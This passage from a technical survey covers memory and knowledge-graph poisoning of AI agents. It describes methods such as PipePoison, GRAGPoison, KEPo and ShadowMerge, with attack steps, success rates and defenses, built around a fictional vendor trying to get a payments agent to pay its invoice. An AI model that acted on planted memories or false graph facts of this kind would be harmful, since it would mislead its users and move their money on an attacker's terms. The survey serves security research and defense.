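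Other researchers have had very different results with the same attacks. When Zang and colleagues ran MINJA against Mem0, it succeeded in 40% to 53% of cases, compared with 3% to 14% in the table. They used GPT-5.4, while Wang and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini. Zang and colleagues also chose different tasks and delivered the poison through outside content instead of conversation. A single success rate for MINJA would therefore mean very little.

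### False records of past successes

Some agents save accounts of how they completed a task so that they can repeat what worked. MemoryGraft, by Srivastava and He (2025), plants false accounts of successful work among them. The agent retrieves one when it gets a similar task and copies the procedure, so the attack needs no separate trigger.

At Quillon's customer, such a record might describe an earlier payment that went through smoothly after the agent checked the invoice number and skipped the vendor review. It wouldn't have to mention Quillon. A false precedent like this could affect more decisions than a false fact about one vendor, because the agent might apply it to every similar payment.

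Wang and colleagues object that MemoryGraft's tests favored the attack by assuming that the agent saves everything it receives, which current memory systems don't do. Dash and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on two existing agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, in their default settings. They placed false records in material that the agents would read during a task. OpenClaw saved 31.7% of the records, and 11.7% of those saved influenced a later session. Hermes Agent saved 73.3%, and 35.5% of those influenced a later session. Overall, about 4% of the false records influenced a later session in OpenClaw and about 26% did in Hermes Agent.

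A bad procedure may also be hard to remove. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues in which an agent distilled its experience into skills over several rounds, each building on the last. Deleting the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### Emails, web pages and tool output

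Most outsiders can't write to an agent's memory or talk to the agent, but they can email its user. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations as they arrive. In one scenario, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

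Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios against five memory designs with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. The agents saved the malicious content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The paper describes the 60% as the rate after retrieval, so the end-to-end rate is probably somewhat lower. Most of the designs save nearly everything, which largely explains the 98%. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it, saved less than 100% of the malicious content.

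ExpeL was also the least likely to act on what it had saved, doing so 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. It stores past sequences of actions and treats them as examples, which Torres and colleagues think makes a false statement less authoritative. The same design made ExpeL vulnerable to an ordinary prompt injection, which succeeded 92% of the time in the session where the agent encountered it.

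Politely worded claims were about as effective as commands at corrupting the assistant's answers, but much less effective at getting it to exceed its permissions, for example by sending email without the user's review. The agents tended to treat the polite claims as optional guidelines.

Adding words to such an email to help a later search find it may make the email less likely to be saved. Across four existing attacks and four memory systems, Zang and colleagues found that rewriting the text to help retrieval cut the rate of successful saving from 59.4% to 47.3%. Saving also hurt retrieval, because the memory system reworded the text and removed some of the search terms. Retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time with the original text but 77.9% with the saved version. It would therefore be wrong to combine the best saving rate from one paper with the best retrieval rate from another.

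Their own attack, PipePoison, runs the text through a local copy of a memory system and works on whichever stage is holding it back. If w, r and u are scores between 0 and 1 for writing, retrieval and use, it calculates three losses:

writing loss = 1 − w

retrieval loss = w(1 − r)

use loss = wr(1 − u)

Suppose w = 0.8, r = 0.5 and u = 0.4. Use has the lowest score, but the largest share of attempts fails at retrieval (0.40, compared with 0.20 at writing and 0.24 at use), so the attacker works on retrieval first. Making the entry more persuasive would achieve little while half of the saved entries never reach the model.

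Zang and colleagues tested the PipePoison attack on 12 combinations of memory system and agent framework (the software that runs the agent's steps), mostly with GPT-5.4. Each memory held 1,000 legitimate entries, including the correct answers. PipePoison succeeded end to end in 73.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for the best competing attack. Without poisoning, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases. When the memory system, framework and models all differed from those the attacker had prepared for, PipePoison still succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases.

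The attack by Torres and colleagues did much worse in these tests. The agents saved its content 41.8% of the time, and it succeeded end to end in 32.0% of cases. The assistants in the original study had only a simulated five-day work week in memory, and most of them saved whatever arrived. PipePoison's own success rate also fell, from 71–76% with one item in the tool's output to 47–52% with ten, mainly because the agent was less likely to save the poisoned item.

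### Eager memory is more useful and more exposed

The HERMES agent was several times more likely than OpenClaw to be misled by a false precedent. Dash and colleagues found the same difference for every type of attack they could try on both agents, which ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows their rate for saving a poisoned entry multiplied by their rate for its later influence.

| How the attacker gets the entry saved | OpenClaw | HERMES |
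|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction to remember something | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| An instruction that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
| A false fact with no instruction | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
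| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' designs. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives repeated claims many chances to get into a summary. It loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only if the agent searches for it. The Quillon cover letter contains a false fact but no instruction. By these figures, it would influence a later session about once in 200 attempts against OpenClaw and more than once in four against HERMES.

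Dash and colleagues conclude that saving information readily and retrieving it automatically make an agent better at long tasks but also easier to poison. Their experiments measured only the poisoning. Results from Yang and colleagues give some support to the claim that these features help with long tasks. They loaded about 50 earlier conversations into each of the five memory systems and later asked questions about them. A-MEM and Memora answered 76.9% and 75.0% correctly, and the other three between 64% and 70%. The poison also affected more later tasks in A-MEM and Memora than in the other systems. Five systems are too few to establish a general trade-off, though, and Torres and colleagues found that stricter rules on saving reduced their agents' accuracy only a little.

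Retrieval seems to account for much of the difference in how often poisoned memories affect each system's later tasks. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, which used GPT-5.6-Luna and started with empty memories, four of the five systems saved the poison in at least about 98% of runs. The share of later tasks affected ranged from 8% to 21%, and from 9% to 46% after the researchers tuned the attack to each system. Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph, had the lowest share both times. In one run that the researchers inspected, it had stored the poison word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that left the poison out. Graphiti also had the lowest rates with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

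Eager saving can also multiply the poison. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save a record of what it did, and that record contains the poison too. With A-MEM and the tuned attack, in about 63% of the tasks where the agent retrieved poison, it retrieved at least one of these later copies. In 13%, it retrieved only later copies, so deleting the original entry would have made no difference.

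### What a full memory does to the poison

Many of these tests used an empty or nearly empty memory, which favors the attacker. An agent that has worked for months has many legitimate entries competing with the poisoned ones for the few places in the search results.

Yang and colleagues gave each system about 50 conversations, around 500 messages, before introducing the poison. The systems saved the poison about as often as before, but all of them retrieved it less often. For A-MEM and Memora, the retrieval rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. For Letta, it fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the poison no longer affected any later task. In the other four systems, the poison affected between 1.5% and 5.3% of later tasks.

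An attacker who needs only one success can still have a good chance at these rates. With Memora, the poison affected 5.3% of later tasks, but each run contained many tasks, so it affected at least one in 45.2% of runs. The second figure is the relevant one for someone at Quillon who wants a single invoice paid.

Zang and colleagues found a weaker effect when they increased the number of legitimate entries from 100 to 3,000. Retrieval of the poison fell, in the worst case from 99% to 77%, but PipePoison still succeeded end to end in 59% to 69% of cases with the largest memory. They had designed it to compete with legitimate entries on the same subject, so a weaker effect is to be expected.

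Diluting a memory with legitimate entries barely weakens attacks that use a trigger. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of legitimate entries from 1,000 to 7,000, the single poisoned entry still came first in the search results more than 95% of the time. A request containing the trigger falls in a part of the embedding space that has few legitimate entries, however many there are elsewhere. A false note about Quillon with no trigger has to compete with every genuine note about Quillon, as a planted passage does in a document collection. Dilution therefore protects best against attackers who can't influence how the later request is worded.

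### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported in February 2026 show that companies try to plant memories in real users' assistants. A button's prompt reaches the assistant as though the user had typed it, which gives the sender an advantage over someone who emails a letter. The rates that Dash and colleagues measured are weak evidence of how well the buttons work, because their attackers couldn't pose as the user. Microsoft gave no overall success rate.

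Security researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning on commercial products. Dash and colleagues cite two 2025 examples, by Palo Alto Networks on Amazon Bedrock and by Johann Rehberger on Google's Gemini. Rehberger asked Gemini to summarize a document containing hidden instructions to save false details about him once he typed an ordinary reply such as "yes". Gemini saved them when he did. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, instructions triggered by the user's agreement had the highest overall success rate on both agents.

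## What graph learning shows about small changes to a graph

In graph learning, researchers train models to make predictions about graphs, such as which accounts in a payment network are fraudulent. They were measuring how few altered edges it takes to mislead these models well before language-model agents began to consult knowledge graphs. They define attacks more precisely than most researchers who study agents do, and they have had time to find out which defenses fail.

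### How a graph neural network uses neighbors

A graph neural network (GNN) makes a prediction about each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbors. In the most common test, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. The model has to work out each paper's subject. A widely studied type, the graph convolutional network (GCN), computes each layer as

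H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

H⁽ˡ⁾ holds a list of numbers for each node, which at the first layer are the node's features. Â is a rescaled table of which nodes are linked, with each node also counted as its own neighbor. Multiplying by Â replaces a node's numbers with a weighted average over its neighborhood. W⁽ˡ⁾ contains the weights learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it, so an attacker can alter the prediction without changing the node itself.

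A simpler rule shows why the number of neighbors matters. Suppose a company links vendors that share owners, addresses or bank accounts, and labels each vendor high-risk or low-risk by a majority vote of its neighbors. Quillon Freight has two high-risk neighbors and one low-risk neighbor, so it is labeled high-risk. If someone adds links to two more low-risk vendors, the vote becomes 3 to 2 for low-risk. For a vendor with 100 neighbors in about the same proportions, 67 high-risk and 33 low-risk, changing the label takes 35 added links. The attacker needs one more link than the margin between the two sides, so if the 100 neighbors were split 51 to 49, three links would be enough.

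### Changing the graph before or after training

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the attack as an optimization problem. Let A be the table of links (1 where two nodes are linked, 0 elsewhere), X the features, y the correct labels and f_θ a model with weights θ. The attacker looks for an altered table à that solves

maximize over Ã: ℓ_attack(f_θ(Ã, X), y)

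subject to: ‖Ã − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ

The loss ℓ_attack measures how bad the predictions are for the owner. The second line limits the attack to Δ changed edges. The limit is written as 2Δ changed entries because each edge appears twice in the table. Such changes are called structural perturbations, a term that also covers adding or deleting nodes.

The attack has two versions, which differ in the graph that the weights come from:

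evasion: θ = argmin over θ′ of ℓ_train(f_θ′(A, X), y)

poisoning: θ = argmin over θ′ of ℓ_train(f_θ′(Ã, X), y)

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the graph after the developers have trained the model on the clean version. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training, so each possible set of changes would produce a different trained model. This makes choosing the changes a nested optimization problem.

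In graph-learning terms, runtime poisoning of an agent's store is evasion, because the model's weights stay fixed while the data it reads changes. Evasion experiments are therefore the closest match to attacks on agents, although many graph papers reserve the word "poisoning" for attacks that change the training data. The exception is when a company retrains its retriever on the store's contents or regularly relearns a graph's embeddings from the current facts. A planted entry then affects the weights of that component, even if the language model stays the same.

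An altered graph can do much more damage when a model is trained on it than when a trained model only classifies it (evasion). Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, changed a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML, a graph of 2,810 papers. A GCN trained on the clean graph classified 85% of papers correctly before the change and 83% after it. A GCN trained on the altered graph classified only 52% correctly, even when they gave it the clean graph to classify. But they had designed the changes to disrupt training, so the small drop in the first case doesn't show that evasion is harmless.

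*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison, based on about 453,000 experiments run under uniform conditions. With one changed edge per target, the Nettack attack caused errors on 27.8% of targets in evasion and 32.5% in poisoning, averaged over three citation graphs and four undefended models. Retraining the model on the altered graph therefore helped this attacker only slightly.

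### Nettack, Metattack and injected nodes

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, one of the first attacks on graph neural networks. Nettack targets one node at a time. It uses a simplified model to estimate the effect of each possible change, makes the most damaging one, and repeats until it reaches its limit on the number of changes. To keep the attack hard to notice, it rejects changes that would visibly alter the graph's distribution of neighbors per node.

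The attacker could make as many changes as the target had neighbors, plus two, counting changes to both edges and features. On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before the attack and 1% after it, even though the researchers retrained the model on the altered graph. Linking targets to random papers on other subjects left 61% correct. When the attacker could alter only five of each target's neighbors and not the target itself, 67% of the targets stayed correct.

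Nettack's budget of d + 2 changes for a node with d neighbors is generous. If a majority vote of its neighbors decided a node's class, d + 1 added edges would be enough to flip it, even if all its original neighbors agreed. Nettack left only 5% of targets with more than 100 neighbors correctly classified, but it could make more than 100 changes to each, so the result doesn't mean that having many neighbors offers no protection.

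Later studies found that nodes with more neighbors are harder to attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that the number of changes needed to mislead a model about one node usually grows in proportion to the node's number of neighbors. In tests by Ngo and colleagues on Cora, a citation graph, changing a single edge after training made an undefended GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of targets, depending on the attack. For the best-connected targets, average error rates across the undefended models were 5% to 28%. Ngo and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the strength of attacks because they included too few well-connected nodes among their targets.

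Metattack, the attack that Zügner and Günnemann used to disrupt training, tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It treats each edge as a setting that the attacker can tune, and traces the training steps backward to estimate how changing that edge would affect the trained model. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a citation graph, or about 400 edges, raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. About 80% of these changes were additions, mostly between papers on different subjects. On Citeseer, another citation graph, changing 5% of the edges made two GNNs less accurate than a model that ignored citations.

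Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* that an outsider often can't change links between existing nodes. But the outsider may be able to create a new node, for example by opening an account. An early attack of this kind, NIPA, adds fake nodes with chosen links and labels before training, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020).

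In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to evasion, adding the minimum of one new node and one edge. They optimized the new node separately for each target and kept its features within limits taken from the existing nodes. Under this attack, a GCN misclassified 100% of targets in a graph from Reddit, 98.6% in a graph of products bought together and 95.0% in Citeseer. These figures presumably include some nodes that the model would have misclassified anyway.

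A GCN averages the numerical features of a node's neighbors, so one added neighbor with carefully chosen features can outweigh several ordinary ones. One added edge would rarely change the result if the neighbors took a majority vote. The attacker still has to find those features. Tao and colleagues calculated them on a stand-in model, while *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses trial-and-error learning against a model that the attacker can't inspect.

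### Defenses that failed once the attacker knew about them

Many defenses for GNNs try to find and remove suspicious edges. Early attacks tended to link nodes with little in common, so a defense called Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features hardly overlap. Researchers usually tested such defenses with attacks designed for an undefended model. These attacks did poorly because they used many of their allowed changes on edges that the defense removed.

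An attacker designs an adaptive attack with the defense in mind. Mujkanovic and colleagues categorized 49 published defenses and built adaptive attacks on seven of the most popular. To get past Jaccard-GCN's filter, the attacker only has to choose edges between sufficiently similar nodes. The first working version of that attack took about half an hour to develop. The first working attack on SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified approximation before classifying, took three days.

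The defenses were on average 40% less robust to adaptive attacks than to the usual ones, with robustness measured by how well accuracy held up as the attacker's budget increased. Almost half did worse than a well-tuned GCN with no defense. On Cora-ML, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges.

These attackers knew the model, its weights, the data and the defense, which few real attackers would. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks tailored to a defense to test a more realistic attacker. In their evasion tests, GNNGuard, a defense that filters edges by the similarity of the nodes they join, kept the average error rate on the three citation graphs to about 5% when the attacker changed one edge. GNNGuard was also one of the seven defenses that proved weaker under adaptive attack, but it may well be enough against an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

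Some good results for defenses mean little, such as those on a graph called Chameleon, where no attack succeeded against GNNGuard because it had deleted every edge. Sophisticated attacks lost much of their advantage against defenses they weren't built for. A crude method that chose edges using only the nodes' features and numbers of neighbors had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion comparisons against defended models.

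The same problem can affect a filter for retrieved passages or memories. If its developers test it only on attacks published before the filter existed, they learn little about how well it would stop an attacker who has studied it. This is one reason researchers are interested in methods such as randomized smoothing, which can prove that no attack up to a given size will change an answer.

### Attacks on models of knowledge graphs

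Citation graphs have only one kind of edge, while a knowledge graph has many relations. A knowledge graph embedding assigns a list of numbers to every entity and every relation, and a model uses them to score how plausible a triple is. In TransE, one of the simplest such models, the score for first entity s, relation r and second entity o is

score(s, r, o) = −‖e_s + e_r − e_o‖

A triple scores well if the first entity's numbers plus the relation's numbers come close to the second entity's. Training raises the scores of the triples in the graph, and the model can then predict facts missing from the graph, such as an undeclared link between two suspects in a fraud case.

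Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, allowed the attacker one edit per prediction, which had to add or delete a triple sharing an entity with the predicted fact. Their method finds the training triple that contributed most to the prediction, then either deletes it or adds a copy with one of its two entities replaced by a very different one. After retraining, these edits pushed the true facts down the model's rankings by up to 62% more than earlier attacks had. The attacker needed the trained embeddings to choose the edit.

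*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021), by the same researchers, tests another attack, which makes a competing false fact look more plausible without adding it directly. Suppose a model has learned that "owns" and "owned by" are inverses, and the attacker wants to hide Quillon's real owner. Adding the triple (Harbor Holdings, owns, Quillon Freight) would make the model more confident that Quillon is owned by Harbor Holdings, and the real owner would fall in the ranking. A filter that looks for false "owned by" triples would miss the added triple.

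Both attacks work through retraining and target the prediction of single missing facts. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ROAR, which is more relevant to agents because it attacks systems that answer multi-hop questions. A security analyst might ask such a system how to stop malware that targets a certain product and launches a certain kind of attack. The system converts the question into an embedding step by step and returns the entities whose embeddings are closest to it.

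The attacker picks a pattern, such as any question about treating an illness that causes a sore throat, and the answer that the system should give. Xi and colleagues assume that the attacker has a partial copy of the graph, with 50% or 70% of its facts, and knows the type of embedding but not the system's exact design or training questions. The attack then has three steps:

1. Train a stand-in reasoning system on the partial copy.
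2. Calculate how the embeddings near the pattern would have to change for matching questions to land close to the chosen answer and other questions to stay where they are.
3. Search for plausible facts that would produce roughly those embeddings, and get the best ones into the real graph.

The attacker may also add misleading evidence to the question, for example by making malware show an extra symptom that the analyst then includes in the search. This affects what the system looks up without changing the graph. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared among the top five results, with up to 100 planted facts and up to two pieces of misleading evidence.

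| Type of question | No attack | Planted facts | Misleading evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: which vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Security: which remedy | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Medicine: which diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Medicine: which treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| General knowledge (Freebase) | 0% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| General knowledge (WordNet) | 0% | 50% | 85% | 86% |

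The medical graph held 5.6 million facts, so 100 planted ones were fewer than two in every 100,000. Accuracy on other questions fell by at most five percentage points in any of the graphs. The planted facts worked through training, because the system learned its embeddings from the poisoned graph. That part of ROAR is therefore an exception to the rule that attacks on a store are evasion. The misleading evidence needed no retraining and did better in every row. A place in the top five is a weaker result than being the system's first choice.

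ROAR was less effective against questions with more conditions, since each condition gives the system more evidence for the correct answer. A payments agent that asks for an approved vendor with a recent review and a verified address should be harder to mislead than one that asks only for an approved vendor. Xi and colleagues also weakened the attack by removing the 30% of facts that fitted their surroundings worst, but this cut the system's top-five accuracy on ordinary vulnerability questions from 100% to 72%.

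### Graph models that use language models

Some newer GNNs get their node features from a language model, which turns each paper's abstract or each product's description into an embedding. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) trained 24 such combinations on poisoned graphs and compared them with models that used simpler features such as word counts.

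With five changes per target, Nettack reduced the accuracy of a GCN using word counts on Cora to 58.2%, a relative drop of 32%. The best combination with a language model kept 67.6%, a relative drop of 21%. The advantage was about as large on a set of papers from 2023 or later, which several of the language models could not have been trained on. Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage to richer features, which contain a lot of information about a node's subject and so make the model less dependent on the node's edges.

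The test conditions somewhat favored the models, because the attackers didn't know which model they were attacking and every target in the Nettack tests had more than ten neighbors. Attackers can also alter text, and Ma and colleagues found that changing both edges and descriptions did more damage than changing either alone. An agent gains little by checking a vendor's graph entries against the vendor's written description if the vendor supplied both.

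### How much of this applies to agents

These attacks are local, and this carries over well to an agent's knowledge graph. A two-layer GNN uses only what lies within two steps of a node, and an agent answering the payment question uses only the few edges that connect Quillon to the outcome of its review. As with document collections, a few changes can therefore be enough, however many facts the graph holds about other vendors.

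Weakly connected entities are also likely to be more exposed for both GNNs and agents, but for agents this depends on how they read the graph. A GNN automatically combines information from all of a node's neighbors. An agent that uses a structured query for the outcome of Review 118 reads only that outcome, so 100 links from Quillon to other vendors would offer no protection. An attacker who can overwrite the outcome, or delete a fact that connects two others, needs only one change. Extra connections help only if the agent looks up several independent records and compares them.

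The methods for finding the best edge to change carry over less well to agents. Many of them use gradients, which estimate how much the model's loss would change if an edge were added or removed. An agent chooses queries, receives text and writes an answer, and an attacker usually has no gradient that runs through all of those steps. The attacker would have to try edits on a similar agent or work out which fact matters, and for Quillon that fact is easy to guess.

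Attacks that shift embeddings may also do nothing to an agent that uses exact queries. The node injected by Tao and colleagues works because a GCN averages the node's features with the target's, and ROAR's planted facts work by moving entities closer together in the embedding space. Neither effect changes the result of an exact query. Both effects matter more when an agent searches the graph by similarity, especially if the company retrains the embeddings as new facts arrive.

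A GNN must also choose from a fixed set of labels, such as the seven subjects in Cora, and most of these experiments counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. An agent, however, can report that the graph lists two outcomes for Quillon's review, look for another source or decline to answer. An attacker who wants an invoice paid needs one particular answer, so the error rates in graph papers are a poor guide to how often an agent would give that answer.

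## Poisoning a knowledge graph through the text it is built from

Few outsiders can directly change the edges of a company's knowledge graph the way attackers do in most graph-learning papers. But in GraphRAG, a language model builds the graph from documents, so an attacker who gets a document into the collection can influence which edges the graph contains.

Suppose someone at Quillon Freight plants a document claiming that the company has passed its review. In plain RAG, the payments agent would read the passage more or less as the attacker wrote it. Before answering any questions, GraphRAG breaks up and rewrites the text, which can weaken or spread the false claim.

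### A planted document's path through GraphRAG

The system splits the collection into chunks, and a language model lists the entities and relations it finds in each one. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, write this extraction step as

Gᵢ = f_extract(cᵢ)

where cᵢ is a chunk and Gᵢ is the small graph extracted from it. The model may leave out the false claim or reword it. It is also likely to drop the copy of the question that PoisonedRAG puts in each passage, because a question contains no complete triple. But a passage that survives can produce many edges. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, planted five passages for each of 150 questions about UK building rules. The graph gained 7,186 relations that came only from planted text, or nearly ten per passage.

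The system then merges the small graphs and combines what the chunks say about each entity. This can work against the attacker. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model tends to write an accurate description when it sees genuine and planted text together. But if the false claim survives, merging attaches it to the same node as the true facts, and the system may retrieve it for any question about Quillon.

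Merging doesn't necessarily settle contradictions. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.5 agents that keep their memory as a graph in Mem0. The attacker sent one ordinary message, worded so that Mem0 would extract a relation with the same first entity and type as a true one, but a different value. Mem0 kept both values. It extracted and merged the false relation in 95.8% of cases and retrieved it in 94.8%, and the agent gave the attacker's answer in 93.8%. A plainly worded false claim succeeded in only 28.9%. Each memory held only about 20 other interactions, so the false relation had little competition.

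Merging can also hide where a claim came from. A test by He used LightRAG, a simpler relative of GraphRAG, with a filter that removed every planted chunk from the search results. The system still gave the attacker's answer to some questions. For two of them, He inspected what the model had read and found the false claim both times in the merged descriptions of entities and relations, which don't record their sources.

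Next, GraphRAG groups closely linked entities into communities, and a language model writes a summary of each. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *KEPo* that a planted claim with few links to the rest of the graph tends to end up in a small, isolated community that the system rarely retrieves. A claim attached to a well-connected entity can get into a summary that the system uses for many questions. Because the communities depend on the whole graph, GraphRAG has to re-index the entire collection when documents change, so deleting the planted document doesn't remove its claims from the graph until the next rebuild.

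The system uses local search for questions about particular entities. It selects the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question and then ranks their relations. Relations between two selected entities come first, and among these the system prefers relations whose entities have many edges (a high degree). It also picks the communities that contain the most selected entities. The model then reads the chosen entities, relations and community summaries, along with some of the original chunks. Global search is meant for broad questions about the whole collection and relies on community summaries.

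### Why PoisonedRAG is weaker against a graph

Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against plain RAG and GraphRAG on four sets of about 300 multi-hop questions, with five short planted texts per question. The table shows the share of questions each system got wrong. The last column is for GRAGPoison, an attack they designed for graphs.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
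|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

Liang and colleagues attribute PoisonedRAG's drop to extraction and node degree. Extraction can lose the false claim or correct it. A false claim that survives extraction usually connects the subject of the question to an entity with few other edges, so it ranks low. In the Quillon case, Review 118 might have edges to an inspector, a site visit and eight other entities, while the "fast-track approval" in the planted document has an edge only to Quillon. The relation leading to Review 118 would then rank higher, and the false one might never reach the model.

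The graph gave modest protection on two of the four sets, and PoisonedRAG still succeeded on more than half the questions in all four. Any wrong answer counts as a success in the table, so the rates may include mistakes the system would have made without an attack.

### GRAGPoison: one false relation for many questions

PoisonedRAG attacks each question separately, whereas GRAGPoison targets a relation that several questions depend on. The payments agent might ask whether Quillon is approved, who reviewed it and when its next review is due. All three questions depend on the triple (Quillon Freight, assessed in, Review 118). If the attacker can make the agent follow (Quillon Freight, assessed in, Review 131) instead, all three answers may change.

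The attacker can't see the graph and works from the questions alone:

1. A language model breaks each question into reasoning steps and guesses which relations it needs. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, then the one that covers the most remaining questions, until every question is covered.
2. For each chosen relation, the attacker writes text that keeps the first entity and replaces the second with another of the same kind. The text dates the change after the original fact, denies that the original still holds and gives a reason.
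3. The attacker adds supporting entities, such as an inspector and a certificate, and connects each of them to both Review 131 and Quillon. This raises the degree of Review 131 and creates a community with many entities relevant to the question.

By default, GRAGPoison uses three versions of the false relation and five supporting entities. When GPT-4o wrote the planted texts, each set affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, and the attack needed 16% to 32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it needed 37% to 58% less. When only the attacker's chosen answer counted as a success, GRAGPoison still succeeded on 74% to 95% of questions.

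Liang and colleagues then removed parts of a version of the attack in which the attacker knew the graph. The full version succeeded on 88.5% of questions on average. Leaving out the dates lowered that rate the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Leaving out the reason for the change lowered it by 11.6 points, and leaving out the denial of the old fact lowered it by 7.0. The dates fell after the end of the model's training data, which made it harder for the model to rely on facts learned in training.

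The supporting entities mattered even more. Adding three of them to an attack that had none raised the success rate by 40% to 60%, while repeating the same planted text barely helped. This is good evidence for the node-degree explanation, because the gain came from more connections rather than more text.

GRAGPoison was less successful against graph-based agent memory, where the attacker can only send messages. When Luo and colleagues adapted it for their tests on Mem0, it succeeded in 43.5% of cases. Mem0 often stored the false relation but retrieved it for only 57.9% of the later questions.

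### Defenses against GRAGPoison

Most of the defenses Liang and colleagues tried made little difference. Rewording the question reduced the attack's success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, because the reworded question still led to the same entities. Letting the model use its own knowledge reduced it by at most 5.8 points. Generating three answers and checking whether their reasoning agreed stopped roughly 10% of attacks on the geography and medical questions, and none on the cybersecurity questions.

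A filter that looked for unnatural text was almost useless when GPT-4o had written the poison. It did somewhat better on poison written by Llama 3.1 8B, but when it caught 80% of the poison, it also wrongly flagged 60% of the genuine text.

Credibility labels worked best. Liang and colleagues rated the trustworthiness of every text in the collection in an added sentence, giving genuine texts 5 out of 5 and questionable ones 3 out of 5. This cut GRAGPoison's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%.

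This result is encouraging, but the researchers assigned the labels themselves and knew which texts they had planted. A company would have to judge each text's trustworthiness by its source, and a false statement on a normally reliable page would get a high rating. Even with accurate labels, nearly half of the attacks succeeded. The labels didn't remove anything from the graph, so the model could still read the false relation and treat it as true.

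### KEPo: presenting the false fact as an update

GRAGPoison uses dates and reasons to make a false fact look like a recent change. KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) builds the whole planted text around this idea. The attacker asks the system the target question to learn its current answer. A language model then writes a short history that starts with background, states the true fact, describes growing doubts about it, and ends with the false fact, which is given a later date and an authoritative source.

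A text of this kind about Quillon would mention the rejection in Review 118, then describe new criteria and a later approval. Mentioning the rejection helps the attacker because it connects the false approval to entities already in the graph. Because the approval comes later, the model can treat it as replacing the rejection.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument based on conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has just read X:

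C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p(Y | X) is the probability the model gives to Y given X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. They argue that a gradual history is less surprising than a bare contradiction and so fits into the graph better. This argument is less convincing than their experiments, because GraphRAG doesn't calculate perplexity when it builds or searches the graph, and part of the predicted improvement comes simply from averaging over a longer text.

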